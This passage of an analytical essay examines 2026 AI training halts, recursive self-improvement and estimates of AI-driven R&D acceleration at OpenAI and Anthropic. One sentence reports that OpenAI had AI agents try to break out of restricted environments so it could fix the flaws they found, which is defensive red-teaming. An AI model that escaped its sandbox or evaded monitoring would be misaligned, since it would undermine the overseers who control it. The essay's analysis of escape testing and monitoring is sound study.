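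None of these halts resembles the five-year ban. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests in August, and no law stopped the companies' rivals. Staff kept their jobs and spent the time on security. During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI restarted training on 1 October.

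The restarts are evidence about the first and fourth premises. OpenAI resumed work gradually, checking each kind separately and moving it to a more secure system first. It also kept new rules, including required monitoring that uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute being monitored. A company whose stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year needs about ten weeks of growth to make up for that, which is longer than either of OpenAI's halts. OpenAI may therefore have had less usable compute for the monitored work after the halts than before them.

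Several strong models came out in the following months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large RL run. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Astra's quality can't be a catch-up from the RL runs that OpenAI had held back longest, because those runs were for future versions of the model.

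TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog summary of company announcements, lists Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It also lists three models that Google released between 9 and 18 November, and pauses at the other two companies are very unlikely to have caused those releases.

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI, which Epoch AI says is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. In Epoch's data from September, that trend would have reached about 168 by 9 November, so Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of it. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the index, so old and new scores may not match, and part of the gap may be an artefact.

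Even if the gap is real, the halts can't explain it. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total. At the usual rate of 14 ECI points a year, a company that made no progress for that long would fall one point behind, and catching up fully would only return it to its old trend. The chips that accumulated would add even less. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a company's stock of chips grows by about 6% in 25 days, which equals nine or ten days of progress, or 0.4 points.

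Nobody could detect an effect that small, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-preview was seven points wide. On the same assumptions, a complete halt would have to last about eight months for the accumulated chips to produce an effect half that size.

More informal evidence, from one user's impression, also shows no sign of an unusual advance at OpenAI. In *AI #197*, published in early December, thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and kept using an Anthropic model for most work.

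OpenAI has since proposed another way to track the pace of progress, by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and a base model is one that has only been through pretraining. After a long ban on large training runs, this record would show whether pretraining had returned to its old trend. But it would not have shown most of what happened in 2026, because the companies mainly stopped reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

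## When released capacity speeds up AI research itself

Most overhangs need people to release them, by lifting a ban, approving a budget or changing a harness. An AI system that does research could also release one by finding better algorithms for chips already in use. The same chips can then run more copies of the system, or a more capable version, which finds further algorithms. Each improvement makes the remaining overhang easier to use, unless new ideas become harder to find faster than the system's research ability grows.

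### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose research doubles the efficiency of AI software in twelve months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The total time then approaches

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 9.6 months | 21.6 | 4 times |
| 5th | 4.9 months | 40.3 | 32 times |
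| 10th | 1.6 months | 53.6 | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 5 days | 59.3 | about 1 million times |

Efficiency rises continuously, passing through every level in the table. But the last ten doublings take less than six months, whereas at the first year's pace they would have taken ten years. If the developer released a model only every six months, customers could get nearly all of that gain in one step. Someone who measured efficiency every year would have some warning, because annual growth would rise from 2-fold in the first year to 2.4-fold in the second, 3.5-fold in the third and 8.6-fold in the fourth.

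Taken literally, the example reaches infinite efficiency at month 60, but only because it assumes that every doubling takes 20% less time than the last. That assumption must fail when few better algorithms are left to discover. If language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, as MacAskill and Moorhouse guess, and human efficiency is the limit, only about 17 doublings are possible, and they would be complete after 58 or 59 months.

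Training time could end the acceleration sooner. If each doubling needs a new model, and each model takes three months to train, the time per doubling stops shrinking after the seventh. Efficiency then grows 16-fold a year, a very fast but constant rate.

### Forethought's estimate of the returns to research

In 2025, Forethought examined what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI research and development (R&D) while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. It calls a runaway result a software intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends mainly on the returns to software research, here called r, which is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software also doubles the output of the AI researchers, so

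length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1, and Forethought calls the second case a fizzle. The 20% in the example above corresponds to an r of about 1.5.

Forethought estimates that software now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the doubling time starts at one month, the first year would go as follows. In the last column, each doubling of software counts as a doubling of effective compute, which normally grows 15-fold a year.

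| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Software after one year | Years of progress at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 13 times | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 46 times | 1.4 |
| 1 | Equally long | 4,096 times | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | No limit after 3.4 months | – |

Even in the top row, where progress fizzles out, AI advances by almost a normal year's progress without any new chips. A pause that stopped only hardware growth might therefore do little at first if AI had already taken over the research.

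The evidence on r comes from past research done by humans. Forethought relied most on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which compared efficiency gains with the number of researchers in the field. The median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Rougher estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought then allowed for improvements that these figures miss, such as better post-training and new abilities, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4.

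Forethought's main uncertainty is how much of the past progress came from hardware. Researchers had more computing power every year, so they could run more experiments and look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware. Forethought therefore cut its guess to between 0.5 and 2. That range leaves both a fizzle and an explosion possible, and Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely". The upward and downward adjustments are both judgements, and together they affect the answer as much as the data do.

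### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI researchers can do little without chips to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

How much fixed compute would hold back automated research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, the same measure used earlier for hardware and software. Suppose AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold, and labour and compute have equal weight. Research output rises 32-fold if the elasticity is 1, only about twofold if it is 0.5, and barely at all if it is close to zero.

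In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute at leading AI companies. Their baseline model suggests that the two are strong substitutes, so automated research could keep accelerating without more chips. Their second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra labour can't make up for a shortage of compute.

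An invented example shows how the same facts can support both. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages, and companies respond by buying four times as much compute per researcher. They appear to have substituted compute for labour, with an elasticity of ln(4) / ln(2), or 2. But suppose a useful experiment now takes four times as much compute as before. An experiment then costs twice as much relative to wages, and each researcher can still run only as many as before. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, because companies haven't substituted at all.

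The disagreement is about whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models. Forethought gives reasons to think they often don't. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so small experiments would have understated it. Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on research compute and wages, and Tom Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

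Prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning need few large experiments, so automated researchers would probably use up the unused capacity there first. The result might be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two processes each use half of a developer's compute and AI removes almost all of the compute one of them needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can improve it more than twofold.

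People can be a bottleneck too. If they still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many copies of an AI do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two effects of better software. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour per chip, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Capability matters more once copies are plentiful. But the paper's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't determine which of Whitfill and Wu's two answers is right.

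### How strong is the loop now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much more productive AI would have to make its developers for progress to go on accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They used three steps:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency.
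2. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. One point therefore takes 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, more efficiency.
3. If one more ECI point raises research productivity by more than 15%, the extra research eventually brings more than another point, and the loop sustains itself.

To estimate the actual gain, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4) / 16, or about 9% per point. The researchers think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but even that estimate gives less than 15% per point.

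Even a loop this weak could eventually make AI progress 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, if staff and chips kept growing as before. Progress would then hold at that pace. At these figures, an improvement worth one point leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.56², and so on, which adds up to 2.3 points. At a loop strength of 0.8, progress would be five times as fast, and at 0.9, ten times. The danger therefore grows well before the loop reaches the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger.

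Their conclusion also depends on how fast software has been improving. They use an estimate of threefold a year but also list one of tenfold. With the tenfold estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the staff's 9%.

### Counting the work that AI leads

In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's own measure of how much research its models do. The company rates tasks from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without a human. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and none was at level 5.

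Part of the apparent jump from 1% to 26% in six months may come from the threshold between levels 3 and 4. If most work was already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a lot of it to level 4. Anthropic also produced the figures itself, from what Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

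Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour worth the compute, but the company did not disclose the starting share.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

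METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes their main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the estimated speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

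METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If it is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A feedback loop well below the self-sustaining threshold could produce that speedup, so METR's finding does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR thought AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

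The twofold figure is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The frontier as a whole may therefore have accelerated much less than Anthropic did. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index consists of easily checked tasks, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

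Staff surveys give far larger numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. If that model is 20 to 25 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain per point rises from 9% to between 10% and 12%, still below the 15% threshold. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing. It also found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

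Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, affected the estimate. thezvi points out that the public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, but the internal models make that much harder to believe. The official estimates rose with newer models, from at least 1.5 in the report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then METR's 1.9.

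The acceleration surprised some close observers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a 2025 study by METR, the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median expert gave 20%. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation index that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first quarter were. No measured area of work has reached level 5 yet.

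Whether the loop can keep strengthening depends largely on the bottlenecks over which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months. But METR's staff changed their minds several times as they received more detail, and they were not confident in their conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

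Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much. He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the missing pages describe capacity that those developers have not yet used.
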